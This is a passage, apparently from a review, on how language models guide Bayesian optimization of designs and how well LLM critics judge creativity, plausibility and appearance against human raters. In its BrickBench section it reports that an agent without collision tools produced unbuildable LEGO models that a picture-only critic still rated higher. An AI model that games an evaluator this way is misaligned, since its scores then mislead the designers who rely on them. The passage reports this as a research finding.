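Regret is how far a tested design falls short of the best one. For each rule, total regret over T tests provably grows at the same rate as in standard Bayesian optimization, even if every suggestion is bad. The rates match up to constant factors and, for the third rule, logarithmic factors.

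That guarantee is weaker for short searches than it sounds. For the first rule, it holds only if the expected number of tests chosen by the language model grows no faster than √T. A probability of 1/√t at test t meets this condition. The model then chooses about 19 of the first 100 tests, but about 9 of the first 25. A designer who can build only 25 prototypes could lose about a third of them to bad suggestions even though the condition is met.

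### What the other safeguards guarantee

The fading exponent in π(x)^(β/t) also limits the harm from a bad guess. Karagözlü and colleagues prove that the search eventually finds the best design even if the guess is bad. The proof covers only a finite list of designs whose results are unrelated to one another, and a rule that always tests the design with the greatest uncertainty. It guarantees success only after more tests than there are designs on the list, so it gives no useful limit on how many tests the search needs.

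HapBO instead puts a floor under the acquisition value. It multiplies the value by

M(x) = (1 − α) + α π(x)

The trust level α is fixed throughout the search and is at most 0.9. Since π lies between 0 and 1, M is never below 0.1. So no promising design can disappear from the search, and the chosen test always has at least a tenth of the highest original acquisition value.

Giroux and colleagues set α from the language model's stated confidence and the source of each belief. A medium-confidence belief based on the model's own knowledge gets an α of 0.325. Suppose such a belief wrongly puts π at 0.1 for the 60 mm stand and 0.8 for the 90 mm one. The factors are then 0.71 and 0.94, so the wrong stand gets 1.3 times the weight of the right one, instead of 512 times.

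The same caution also weakens a good guess. With the two values of π swapped, the flat surrogate's EI falls from 17 to about 16 for the 60 mm stand and from 24 to about 17 for the 90 mm stand, so the search still tests the wrong one, 90 mm. Raising α to 0.5 changes the values to 15 and 13, and the search then tests the 60 mm stand.

For expected improvement with noise-free tests and a fixed correlation function, Giroux and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks at the usual rate, up to a factor of at most 10. This factor is the value of 1/M at the best design, which is 1.4 for the misplaced guess with α at 0.325. A guess that is right about the best design does not loosen this bound, however wrong it is elsewhere. With noisy tests and another common acquisition function, the bound has an extra term that can grow in proportion to the number of tests, because the trust placed in the guess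 never decreases.

In experiments on 40 tuning tasks, HapBO's average final shortfall was 0.0026, against 0.0092 for the matching search without a prior. When the researchers placed the prior at the worst known settings, HapBO did poorly at first and then largely recovered. They acknowledge that a misleading prior can still make a short search do worse than it would with no prior. On the design of a solar power plant, the prior hardly mattered. The best designs scored 4,881 with it and 4,878 without it.

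*Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) limits the harm from misleading guidance in a different way. In LGBO, its system, the language model names a promising region or point before each test and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The system raises the surrogate's average estimate there by that many standard deviations, so a confidence of 0.5 raises it by half a standard deviation, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Where earlier tests have left little doubt about the scores, the standard deviation is small, so the language model can hardly change the estimate.

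The theorem gives an upper limit on total regret. The limit depends on B, which measures how far the true function departs from the prior mean. Misleading guidance adds a fixed amount to B, so the limit rises but keeps the same rate of growth. Well-aligned guidance multiplies B by √(1 − a²), where a is the alignment and 1 is perfect, so an alignment of 0.8 reduces B to 60% of its original value. The proof assumes a single region fixed at the start, but the real system can name a new one before every test.

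In a test on 3D-printed crossed-barrel structures, LGBO found the toughest designs, though a standard Gaussian process also did reasonably well on this problem, which had only four dimensions to adjust. In a laboratory search for a battery electrolyte, LGBO passed 90% of the best observed value by the sixth round, while the other methods needed more than ten. Replacing the language model's regions with random ones slowed the search on a chemical-analysis task, so the benefit there came from the content of the guesses.

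Unlike HapBO's floor and LGBO's shift, *CALIPER* (Chen, Ban and Fu, 2026) takes into account how accurate the guesses have been so far. It does this separately for each objective, because a language model might guess a phone stand's mass well and its stability badly. The language model plays several experts who score every candidate on every objective. After each test, the experts whose guesses were closest to the result gain weight for that objective only.

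The weighted guesses form the prior mean, and the Gaussian process learns the residual. For each objective, the system calculates how well a Gaussian process explains past results with and without the prior. If the prior makes the results harder to explain, its influence shrinks towards zero.

Chen and colleagues tested CALIPER on choosing molecules scored on two objectives. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the chosen molecules match or beat. On one dataset, a fixed prior reduced hypervolume from 0.622 to 0.574, while CALIPER kept it at 0.622. On two others, the differences between CALIPER and no prior were within the variation between runs. The language model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for this checking, because on one dataset it tended to be higher when the model's errors were larger.

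Experiments support CALIPER, but no theorem bounds the harm that bad guesses can do. In an artificial test in which every expert was misleading, hypervolume was 0.436 without a prior and 0.392 with a fixed one. The evidence-based weights alone raised it to 0.426, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The search can't avoid every loss, because it has to use some tests to find out that the guesses are wrong.

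## Judging whether a design is good or plausible

When a search tests real designs, measurements can correct a language model's bad guesses. Many qualities, such as whether a sketch is creative or a furnished room makes sense, can't be measured with an instrument, so designers ask experienced people to judge them. Researchers have begun to ask models instead. The model's score then replaces the measurement, and later steps may not expose its mistakes, so researchers first test the model on designs that people have already rated.

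### Building a critic

A critic is usually an off-the-shelf model with a detailed prompt. For the phone stand, the prompt could contain:

- the task, which is to hold a phone upright on a desk;
- the criterion, such as usefulness or creativity;
- the scale, for example 1 to 6;
- a few other stands with the scores a designer gave them;
- the new stand, as a picture, a description or both;
- the form of the answer, for example a description of the stand, a justification and then the score.

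In *AI Judges in Design*, a 2026 manuscript for the *Journal of Mechanical Design*, Edwards, Tehranchi and colleagues built critics by giving a model examples scored by an expert, and tested several versions on 50 sketches. The examples show the model what an expert means by "creative" without retraining it, a technique called in-context learning. Nine examples worked best, and 15 or 20 brought no improvement. A picture of the new sketch helped, but pictures of the examples did not, so each example was only a text description and a rating. The critic had to write its justification before the rating. The order matters because a language model writes from beginning to end, so a justification that comes after the score can't influence it.

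The numbers on the scale also need to be defined. Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026), in *FLOORA*, asked ten practising architects to rate floor plans for apartment buildings from 1 to 5, based on how long each plan would take to fix. A plan that was ready to use got a 5, one that needed about a minute of correction got a 4, and one that needed more than five minutes got a 1. They wrote this scale for people, but it would also suit a critic's prompt, because two raters can disagree about "good" more easily than about five minutes of work.

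A critic can also compare two designs and pick the better one. This avoids having to define what each score on a rating scale means, but it doesn't show whether either design is good. Models sometimes favour a design because of its position in the prompt, so researchers often ask twice with the order swapped.

### Five stands and three critics

Several ways of comparing a critic's scores with a person's can lead to opposite conclusions. In an invented example, a designer scores five phone stands 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and three critics score the same stands.

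| | Scores | Mean error | Mean difference | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous critic | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Constant critic | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Reversed critic | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 2.4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The mean error ignores the direction of each error, but errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean difference. Rank correlation compares only the order of the designs. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when they are reversed, and undefined when a critic gives every design the same score.

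The weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which suits ratings on a scale, is

κ = 1 − D / D₀

Here D is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same design. D₀ is the average squared difference when each score from one rater is paired with every score from the other. For the generous critic, D is 1 and D₀ is 5. For the constant critic, D equals D₀, so kappa is zero.

An equivalence test checks whether the mean difference is small enough to ignore. At the usual 5% level, a critic passes if

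|d| + 1.645 s / √n < margin

where d is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of designs. Suppose the pattern in the table continued over several hundred stands and the margin was one point. The constant and reversed critics would pass, and the generous critic would fail. Yet the generous critic is the only useful one, since subtracting a point from each of its scores makes it perfect.

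If the designer only wants a shortlist, the overlap between the top-ranked sets matters most. The usual measure is the number of designs in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Two people who each pick half of a large collection at random will have an overlap of about a third, so a moderate overlap can be little better than chance.

### 934 milk frothers

Edwards and colleagues applied all of these measures to 934 early sketches of milk frothers. In earlier studies, two experts and three novices had rated every sketch from 1 to 6 for uniqueness, creativity, usefulness and drawing quality. The experts had graduate degrees or graduate coursework in a field related to engineering design. The novices had trained on benchmark sketches that experts had picked.

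The researchers set aside 50 sketches on which the experts agreed and chose the nine examples from these, spread evenly over the scale. About 875 sketches remained for the test. Three of the five critics ran on GPT-4o. One received no examples, one received only text, and one received text and a picture of the new sketch. The other two also received text and a picture, but ran on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. All three models are now old. The researchers ran the test three times with different examples.

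They compared each critic with each expert using nine tests. In seven, the critic passed if its result was no more than 20% worse than the experts' agreement with each other. The other two were an equivalence test with a margin of one point and the Wilcoxon test, which checks for a systematic difference between two sets of ratings. The table shows results from the first creativity run, with asterisks marking passes.

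| Test | Expert 1 and Expert 2 | Pass mark | o3 and Expert 1 | o3 and Expert 2 | Novice 3 and Expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | 0.24 | at least 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24* | −0.06 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.24 | at least 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.24* | −0.05 |
| Rank correlation | 0.21 | at least 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Mean error | 1.26 | at most 1.51 | 1.29* | 1.08* | 1.50* |
| Mean difference, ignoring sign | 0.20 | at most 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
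| Spread of the differences | 3.16 | at most 3.79 | 2.99* | 2.67* | 3.60* |
| Overlap of top-ranked sets | 0.58 | at least 0.46 | 0.57* | 0.61* | 0.57* |
| Equivalence within one point | – | yes | yes* | yes* | yes* |
| No systematic difference | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Tests passed | | | 4 | 7 | 4 |

In all three runs, the o3 critic passed four tests against Expert 1 and seven against Expert 2. The novices passed between three and five.

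Novice 3's creativity ratings agreed with Expert 1's no better than chance, yet Novice 3 passed the same four tests as o3. Novice 1, whose kappa against Expert 1 was −0.01, also narrowly passed the equivalence test. The mean difference of 0.88 plus an allowance for chance of about 0.10 came to 0.98.

The choice of margin explains part of this. Edwards and colleagues chose one point because the two experts' ratings of a sketch differed by about one point on average. But the equivalence test uses the mean difference, in which positive and negative differences cancel, and the experts' mean difference for creativity was only 0.20, a fifth of the margin.

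Several of the other tests barely distinguished between the raters. All five critics and all three novices passed the tests for spread and overlap against both experts. None passed the tests for mean difference or systematic difference, and the experts would have failed the systematic difference test against each other. So every rater passed at least two tests, and none could pass more than the seven that o3 passed. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was almost identical to kappa, so including a test for each largely counted the same evidence twice.

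The baseline, the agreement between the two experts, was also low. Their intraclass correlation was 0.24 for single ratings, which the standard Spearman–Brown formula converts to a reliability of about 0.39 for the average of their ratings. Edwards and colleagues say that researchers usually accept 0.7 or more for the average rating of a panel. A critic can therefore match the experts' level of agreement and still be a poor guide to creativity.

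For the same reason, o3's lower mean error against Expert 2 (1.08, compared with 1.26 for Expert 1) does not necessarily mean that o3 is a better judge of creativity than either expert. When two people rate inconsistently, both add to the difference between their scores. A more consistent critic adds less, so its scores can be closer to one expert's than the other expert's are.

### Useful is harder than unique

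The results varied widely by criterion. The table gives the average number of tests passed over the three runs, first against Expert 1 and then against Expert 2. For the novices, it gives the range.

| | o3 | o1 | GPT-4o without examples | Three novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | 7.7 / 7.0 | 7.3 / 8.7 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 5.0–9.0 / 3.0–9.0 |
| Creativity | 4.0 / 7.0 | 4.0 / 5.7 | 2.0 / 3.0 | 3.0–4.0 / 4.0–5.0 |
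| Drawing quality | 4.3 / 8.7 | 8.0 / 7.3 | 7.3 / 8.0 | 2.0–5.0 / 8.0 |
| Usefulness | 3.7 / 1.7 | 2.7 / 1.3 | 2.7 / 1.7 | 1.0–3.3 / 1.0–2.0 |

GPT-4o judged drawing quality well without any examples, so it seems to have had a suitable standard already. It needed examples to judge uniqueness, which depends on what the other sketches look like.

Every critic did badly on usefulness, partly because the experts agreed with each other most on this criterion, which made the pass marks stricter. But the o3 critic also gave higher usefulness ratings than either expert, while the experts' ratings did not differ systematically from each other. According to the abstract, the reasoning critics consistently beat two of the three novices on every criterion. However, when usefulness ratings were compared with Expert 2's, o3 beat only one novice.

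Edwards and colleagues suggest that the experts judged usefulness by rules of thumb that a few examples can't convey. If so, critics are weakest on usefulness, which is the criterion closest to an implicit constraint. For example, a phone stand that tips over isn't useful, even if it is unique, creative and well drawn.

The second part of the study used 143 sketches of smartphone holders, which three experts had rated for uniqueness and for technical goodness, meaning how well the design suited 3D printing. Two experts provided the baseline, so the third could take the same tests as the critics. On technical goodness, the third expert passed all nine tests against both colleagues in every run. The o3 critic passed an average of 5.0 against one and 7.3 against the other, and the o1 critic passed 2.0 and 2.7. On uniqueness, o3 came close to the third expert when the reference was Expert 2 (8.3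 tests versus 9.0) but not when it was Expert 1 (3.3 versus 7.7). Expert 1 also differed from the other two, so o3 may have learned the more common standard.

Language model critics are cheaper than human experts. Edwards and colleagues assume that an expert earns $200 an hour and rates a sketch in 15 seconds, which comes to 83 cents per sketch, while the o1 critic cost about 17 cents. Their estimate of the savings assumes that an expert rates only nine sketches as examples. But in the study, the examples came from sketches on which two experts agreed, and finding nine of those across the whole scale takes more than nine ratings.

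### When experts and a formula disagree

For some qualities, researchers have written a formula that they don't fully trust. Such cases can show whether a critic has picked up what the formula leaves out. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tested this on crystals.

Electrons in a crystal can have only certain energies, which physicists plot as curves called bands. A flat band near the Fermi level, roughly the energy up to which electrons fill the bands, can indicate unusual magnetism or superconductivity. The formula considers only bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of that level over at least half of the plot, and measures the width of the flattest one. It ranks a crystal last if no band qualifies, even if one is perfectly flat over 40% of the plot.

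Ten experts looked at 200 pairs of crystals and chose the crystal in each pair with the flatter band. The formula agreed with the majority of experts in 83% of the 193 pairs for which both had a preference. The experts' departures from the formula do not seem to be just careless mistakes, because experts tended to depart from it on the same pairs. If two experts each departed from the formula independently at random in 20% of the pairs, they would disagree with each other in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of them. In 44 of the 45 possible pairings of experts, the two disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicted.

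Experts tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs of crystals, which can produce the same pattern. Okabe and colleagues simulated this effect and reproduced only about half of the observed gap. The experts therefore seem to share a standard that the formula doesn't capture. Part of that standard may be a preference for bands that are flat over only a short stretch.

The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 the same images and question, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They showed each pair in both orders and counted conflicting answers as undecided. Both the model and the expert majority made a clear choice in 172 pairs. GPT-5.4 agreed with the experts on 138 of these (80%) and with the formula on 115 (67%). Of the 27 pairs where the experts and the formula disagreed, it agreed with the experts on 25. It did so about as often without the captions that named each crystal's composition,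 so it was probably not relying on information about particular compounds from its training data.

GPT-5.4 was still less reliable than a person. Two experts agreed on 86.5% of the pairs, and one expert would agree even more often with the majority of the others. Surprisingly, the model made most of its errors on pairs where the experts and the formula did not conflict. It matched the experts on only 113 of those 145 pairs, or 78%.

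These counts suggest using the formula and the model together. When GPT-5.4 and the formula chose the same crystal, the experts chose it too in 113 of 115 pairs. In the other 57 pairs, the experts sided with the model only 25 times, so those 57 are the ones to show to a person. Nobody has tested this rule on new pairs, and the figures come from one set of crystals.

*FLOORA* reports similar agreement on a much larger sample of floor plans. Its critic, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared two drawings for the same building outline on architectural quality, geometry and usability. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting answers counted as a tie. Across 10,000 pairs, it agreed with the architects' preferences 77.5% of the time.

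Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues used this critic, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare their own small model with much larger ones. It picked the small model's plans in 74% to 92% of comparisons on the outlines of real buildings. In a separate test on 100 outlines, people picked the small model as the best in 89.3% of evaluations, which agrees with the critic's overall result. The researchers chose Gemini 3.5 Flash because it drew the best plans of the large models, which doesn't necessarily make it the best judge. It also judged its own plans, but a bias towards them would have lowered the small model's score.

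The study also shows why floor plans need a critic as well as rules. Some plans from the large models passed every automatic check for gaps, overlaps, corridors and apartment sizes but still had poorly connected corridors or awkwardly shaped apartments.

### Checking plausibility by rule

A plausible room is one that could exist and that people would find normal. What is normal can be counted, which gives rules a better chance here than with creativity. Sengupta, Ao and Cascante-Bonilla (2026), in *SceneCritic*, collected statistics on 79 kinds of object from 6,813 professionally designed rooms, 1,511 scans of real interiors and 61,530 labelled photographs. Their evaluator, SceneCritic, reads the positions and sizes of the furniture directly and never looks at a picture. It checks the following:

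- **Size.** Each dimension of an object should lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles for its kind. A small deviation costs half the credit and a large one costs all of it.
- **Company.** Objects that usually occur together, such as a desk and a chair, should be within 2 m of each other. For weaker associations, the limit is 3.5 m.
- **Completeness.** The room should contain the objects in the brief, with none missing and none extra.
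- **Orientation.** An object should have its back to a wall, face the centre of the room or face a partner object, depending on its kind. One of these is enough.
- **Overlap.** No two objects should overlap by more than 20 cm.

Some of these rules are lenient. An object passes the orientation check if it is within 75° of the right direction, so a chair turned 70° away from its desk gets full marks. The overlap score is the share of pairs that don't collide, so a room with ten objects, two of them in the same place, scores 44 out of 45, or 98%. The statistics can also penalise a good but unusual room, much as a language model can invent a constraint, but the designer can see which rule the room broke and overrule it.

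Sengupta and colleagues compared SceneCritic with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model that scored pictures of the same rooms. The rooms came from three systems, *Holodeck*, LayoutGPT and the newer LayoutVLM, each run on two models. Gemini's scores were unstable. When it scored the same top views of one set of LayoutGPT rooms a second time, its average score for how well the objects fitted together rose from 51.1 to 59.9.

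The camera angle also affected the ranking. Another set of LayoutGPT rooms had the highest overall average of the six sets when Gemini scored views from above, and the lowest when it scored views from the left. The sets' averages differed by only a few points, so small changes in the scores were enough to reverse the ranking.

To find out which evaluator was closer to human judgement, the researchers collected 594 choices from people who compared rooms in pairs.

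| | Agreement with people, easy rooms | Agreement with people, complex rooms |
|---|---|---|
| SceneCritic | 94% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59% | 47% |

SceneCritic was clearly better, but the percentages come from few results. For the easy rooms, people compared six pairs of systems (every pairing of four) on three criteria, giving 18 results. SceneCritic agreed with people on 17 of them, or 94%, including every comparison of overlap. Gemini did worst on overlap, although colliding furniture should be easy to see.

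A model that gives unreliable scores can still give useful advice, because it can correctly point out a specific fault, such as a chair that faces the wall. In another experiment, Sengupta and colleagues had models furnish a room and then revise it after feedback, with SceneCritic scoring the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash's layouts scored 43.7 for orientation after feedback from simple rules, 50.7 after feedback from a language model that read the layout as text, and 55.8 after feedback from a vision-language model that looked at pictures.

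This advantage was not general. The simple rules checked only whether objects were present, inside the room and clear of each other, so they couldn't have helped with orientation. With VL-Reasoner-72B, orientation was better after text feedback (47.4) than after image feedback (44.0). DeepSeek-3.2V, working without pictures, reached 64.4 with the simple rules alone, so the choice of model mattered more than the kind of feedback. The scores also depend on SceneCritic's criteria for correct orientation, since the researchers didn't ask people to rate the repaired rooms.

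### Judging LEGO designs

*BrickBench* (Kulits, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses programs for what they can check and a vision-language model as a critic for the rest. In this benchmark, AI agents design LEGO models from real parts to meet 300 briefs, such as a pelican riding a bicycle. A program tests whether the parts fit together without colliding and whether the design stays upright. The critic answers yes-or-no questions about whether the design matches the brief, for example whether the dog has a hat.

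The critic then compares two designs for the same brief. It sees four views of each and picks the one that looks better designed by the standard of an official LEGO set. To keep this judgment separate from how well each design follows the brief, the prompt omits the brief and tells the critic to look at how the design uses its pieces, not at its subject. The critic sees each pair in both orders. Unlike the critics for milk frothers, it answers with a single letter and no justification.

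Kulits and colleagues turn the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If one agent has a rating Δ points above another, the predicted chance that the critic prefers its design is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The gap between the best and worst of nine agents was 545 points, which gives a chance of about 96%.

To validate the critic, the researchers had 102 people make 4,080 comparisons of the same kind and calculated a second set of ratings from them. The two sets of ratings put 34 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents in the same order. This is strong evidence that the critic can rank agents, but much weaker evidence that it can judge a single design. A critic that prefers the better agent's design only 60% of the time will still favour that agent in a majority of 100 comparisons about 97% of the time, if its errors are independent. A designer choosing between two phone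 stands gets only one comparison, so agreement on individual pairs, as in the studies of crystals and floor plans, is more relevant.

The raters came from an online recruitment service, so their view of good design may differ from a LEGO designer's. In a separate study, five people familiar with LEGO design saw pairs of models, one designed by an agent and one by a person, and had to pick the person's. They were right in 323 of 360 ratings (90%). They mistook GPT-6 Astra's designs for human work most often, in 4 of 21 pairs.

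Kulits and colleagues take this as a measure of design quality. The measure is indirect because the two models in each pair had similar numbers of parts but different subjects, and the raters had to recognise the human design, not choose the better one. They could have identified an agent's design by its style even if it was good. Since people made these choices, we also can't tell from the result whether the critic would detect the difference.

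In another experiment, the critic rewarded designs that could not be built. The agents normally work with tools that report loose or colliding parts. With these tools, GPT-5.6 Luna produced a buildable model for every brief. Without them, it did so for fewer than 1% of the briefs, and its designs had an average of 156 pairs of colliding parts. Yet its overall Elo rating, which combines design quality with how well the model matches the brief, rose from 898 to 960. The critic saw only pictures of the models, and the agent could make models that looked better in pictures when it didn't have to make the parts fit.

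## Judging taste and appearance

A program can detect colliding parts in a LEGO model, which are a fault however good the model looks in a picture, but no program can establish in the same way that a phone stand is ugly. People disagree about appearance even when they look carefully, and the same person may want a plain stand for an office and a bright one for a child's desk. A design brief can also have several good answers that look very different.

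A test of taste therefore has to specify whose taste counts. In an invented example, 100 buyers choose between three phone stands. Fifty choose steel, 30 choose oak and 20 choose red plastic. A jury of product designers prefers oak, and the designer who commissioned the test wants red plastic to match the rest of a range. A critic that picks steel has predicted the buyers' most common choice, but its pick differs from those of the jury, the commissioning designer and half of the buyers.

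Agreeing with experts, predicting what a given public prefers and predicting what one designer wants are different goals, and a critic that achieves one may not achieve the others.

### Finding flaws in a layout

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) altered professional graphic designs by moving elements, changing fonts or adjusting colours. Only some of these changes make a design worse, so several people voted on whether each altered design had a particular flaw, such as poor balance or illegible text. Their votes are the correct answers in the benchmark, AesEval-Bench, which covers twelve aspects of layout, colour, type and graphics.

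The table gives the scores of four models. The first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows the overlap between the model's box and the correct one, as a share of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the design has the flaw | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Pick the faulty region from three, or "none" | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
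| Leave a sound design unmarked | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Draw a box around the flaw | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

GPT-5 did best on all four. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no clear advantage over those that An and colleagues class as non-reasoning, which include GPT-5. All of these models are now old.

Locating the flaw was much harder than reporting it. Two boxes of equal size that share a third of their area have an overlap of 0.20, so GPT-5's average is poor. The scoring is also strict because it counts only the altered element as the flaw. If the researchers moved a heading onto a photograph, a model that marks the photograph gets little credit, even though moving either one would fix the layout.

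Even the accuracy of 0.73 may be less impressive than it looks. In another experiment, An and colleagues trained a small model only on flawed designs, and it got just 21% of the yes-or-no questions right. It most likely reported a flaw every time. If so, the flaw is present in only about 21% of the questions, and a program that always answered "no flaw" would score about 79%, more than GPT-5. Separate error rates for flawed and sound designs, like those in CORE-100, would resolve this uncertainty.

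Training on 30,000 suitable examples raised the same small model's score for drawing boxes from 0.05 to 0.22, slightly above GPT-5's. Each example included an explanation that linked the flaw to a position in the design. Without these explanations, the model reached only 0.08.

### A panel with 22 criteria

*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with professional designers. In its benchmark, eleven AI models design apps in Figma, a professional program for designing interfaces. Each of the 84 tasks specifies the screens (about nine on average), content and functions but leaves the layout open.

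Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored every design on 22 criteria, with a written definition for each score. For unused space, a design gets 3 points if the empty areas suit the content, 2 if a local gap makes a screen look sparse, and 0 if gaps dominate the screen and push the main content apart. Each model scored each design three times, and the final score, out of 53, is the average of the nine totals.

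Designers then compared pairs of designs for the same task without knowing which models had made them. The panel's scores, based on detailed criteria, agreed with the designers' choices in 76.6% of the comparisons. Agreement dropped to 71.2% when the same judges scored six broad dimensions without detailed definitions, and to 65.6% when they gave a single overall score without any criteria.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often designers agreed with each other, so it is unclear how close the panel is to the best possible result. It is close if two designers agree on 80% of pairs, but well short of it if they agree on 95%.

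The panel was better at ranking the models. It put 48 of the 55 pairs in the same order as the designers. Of the other seven, one was tied in the designers' ranking, and six were among five models that the designers rated almost equally, with win rates between 46.8% and 49.5%.

Two of the three judges were also contestants. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with both the panel and the designers, and its win rate with the designers was 78%, so a bias towards its own work can't be the main reason for its position.

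Much of what the panel scored is closer to merit than to taste. The criteria include whether users can find the main actions, whether the data on different screens match, and whether the layers in the file have sensible names. Only one criterion, worth 2 of the 53 points, is about overall visual polish.

### Award-winning work as a yardstick

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used professional awards as their standard in *DesignTaste*. They took 100 posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 works in 20 categories from the Art Directors Club awards. For each work, they reconstructed a brief that gives the subject and purpose but leaves the appearance open. One brief is for a poster that announces a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal and makes clear that swimmers need a ticket.

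Six image generators each produced one picture per brief. GPT-6.1 Sol then scored every picture, including the award-winning work, from 0 to 10 on five qualities, without being told its source. The table shows the results for posters. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst had the second-highest total among the generators.

| | Winning posters | ArtArk | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of the theme | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
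| Originality | 7.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Visual organisation | 7.0 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Aesthetic expression | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Finish | 8.0 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Weighted total (out of 100) | 78.3 | 79.6 | 75.8 |

All six generators scored lower than the winners on originality, for both posters and other works. ArtArk was the only one with a higher total than the winners, by 1.4 points on posters and 0.4 on the other works. Its lead on posters came entirely from visual organisation, and on the other criteria combined it trailed by 0.6 points.

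No designer rated the pictures, so the study doesn't measure how well GPT-6.1 Sol's scores agree with people's. The only human judgments it draws on are the juries' choices of winners, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored ArtArk's poster above the winning one for 57 of the 100 briefs. For the swimming parade, it gave ArtArk's poster 82.5 and the winner 67. ArtArk may make better posters than the winners of a major competition, or GPT-6.1 Sol may simply judge by a different standard from the juries.

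There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. The winning posters scored lowest on visual organisation, which includes hierarchy and legibility, and an experimental poster may disregard these on purpose. The judge's instructions were to distinguish deliberate roughness from mistakes, but nobody checked whether it did. For the other works, the judge saw only the first picture on the award's web page, and that picture might show a detail of a larger project.

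The researchers may also have a stake in the ranking, because ArtArk shares its name with the online account that hosts the benchmark's code. That would not explain the originality result, though, because ArtArk fell short on originality too.

### Replacing the participants in a preference test

Designers often find out what the public likes by running a preference test, in which people choose between alternative designs and explain their choice. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) repeated 29 real tests with language models in place of the participants. Different organisations had run the original tests with a total of 2,073 people on UXtweak, an online research platform. The tests contained 78 choices between designs such as app screens, page layouts and illustrations.

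In the main version, GPT-4.1 received the pictures, the questions and a description of the participants as a group, including their ages, education and personality types. It then wrote answers for the same number of people. The most popular design in its answers was also the participants' favourite in 53% of the choices. This is a weak result, because guessing would be right half the time with two designs and a third of the time with three.

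The newer GPT-5.2 picked the real favourite in 65% of the choices. Kuric and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-4.1, but 78 choices are too few to rule out a real gain of this size.

GPT-4.1 also understated how strongly the public preferred some designs over others. Normalised entropy, which is 0 if everybody picks the same design and 1 if all designs are equally popular, averaged 0.86 for people and 0.93 for GPT-4.1. With two designs, those values correspond to splits of about 72 to 28 and 65 to 35.

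Simulating the participants one at a time caused the opposite problem. GPT-4.1 chose much the same design for everybody, even though each simulated person had an individual description, and entropy fell to 0.28, equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5. The spread of choices differed significantly from that of the real participants in 91% of the tasks, compared with 44% when GPT-4.1 simulated the group as a whole. Removing the details from the group description only raised the 44% to 46%, so GPT-4.1 apparently made little use of them.

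The models gave poor reasons even when they chose the right design. People often pointed to a specific difference between the designs, such as the position of an element, or described how a design made them feel. The models tended to praise general qualities such as clarity, and sometimes praised a button that was the same in every option. Other answers paired a generic compliment with an unrelated complaint, as in "Visibility is great, but makes me hesitant to recommend". Some human participants disliked all the options, but the simulated participants never did. A designer would learn little from the models' answers about how to improve the losing design.

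All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, which runs tests with real people, so they have an interest in these findings. They also don't report how well one group of participants predicts another. The tests averaged about 71 people each. If 55% of the public prefers one of two designs, most participants in a test of that size will prefer the other about a fifth of the time, and a correct prediction of the public's favourite would then count as wrong. The real preferences were clearer than that on average, so chance explains only part of the 47% of choices that GPT-4.1 got wrong.

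### Where ratings match better

Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, report much better agreement. They asked six models to rate the creativity of pictures from 1 to 5 without seeing any examples. On 992 pictures made with DALL-E 3, an image generator from OpenAI, the models' ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.68 with the average rating of three trained people. On 1,500 hand-drawn sketches, the correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.68. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best on both sets.

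The three people's ratings of the generated pictures had a reliability of 0.66. If that is the reliability of their average rating, the highest correlation a critic could be expected to reach is √0.66, or about 0.81, so 0.68 is a good result.

People and models agreed on sketches partly because both gave higher ratings to sketches with more lines. After Orwig and Beaty controlled for this, the correlations fell to between 0.17 and 0.56 for sketches but hardly changed for the generated pictures.

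Every model also rated the generated pictures higher than people did and the sketches lower, a bias that the correlations do not show. People gave the sketches an average of 2.95, while the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19, even though the models were prompted to judge the originality of the idea and not the quality of the drawing. A critic like this could rank a set of sketches but would underrate a rough sketch relative to a polished rendering. Step-by-step reasoning did not bring the ratings closer to people's, which is consistent with the results from AesEval-Bench.

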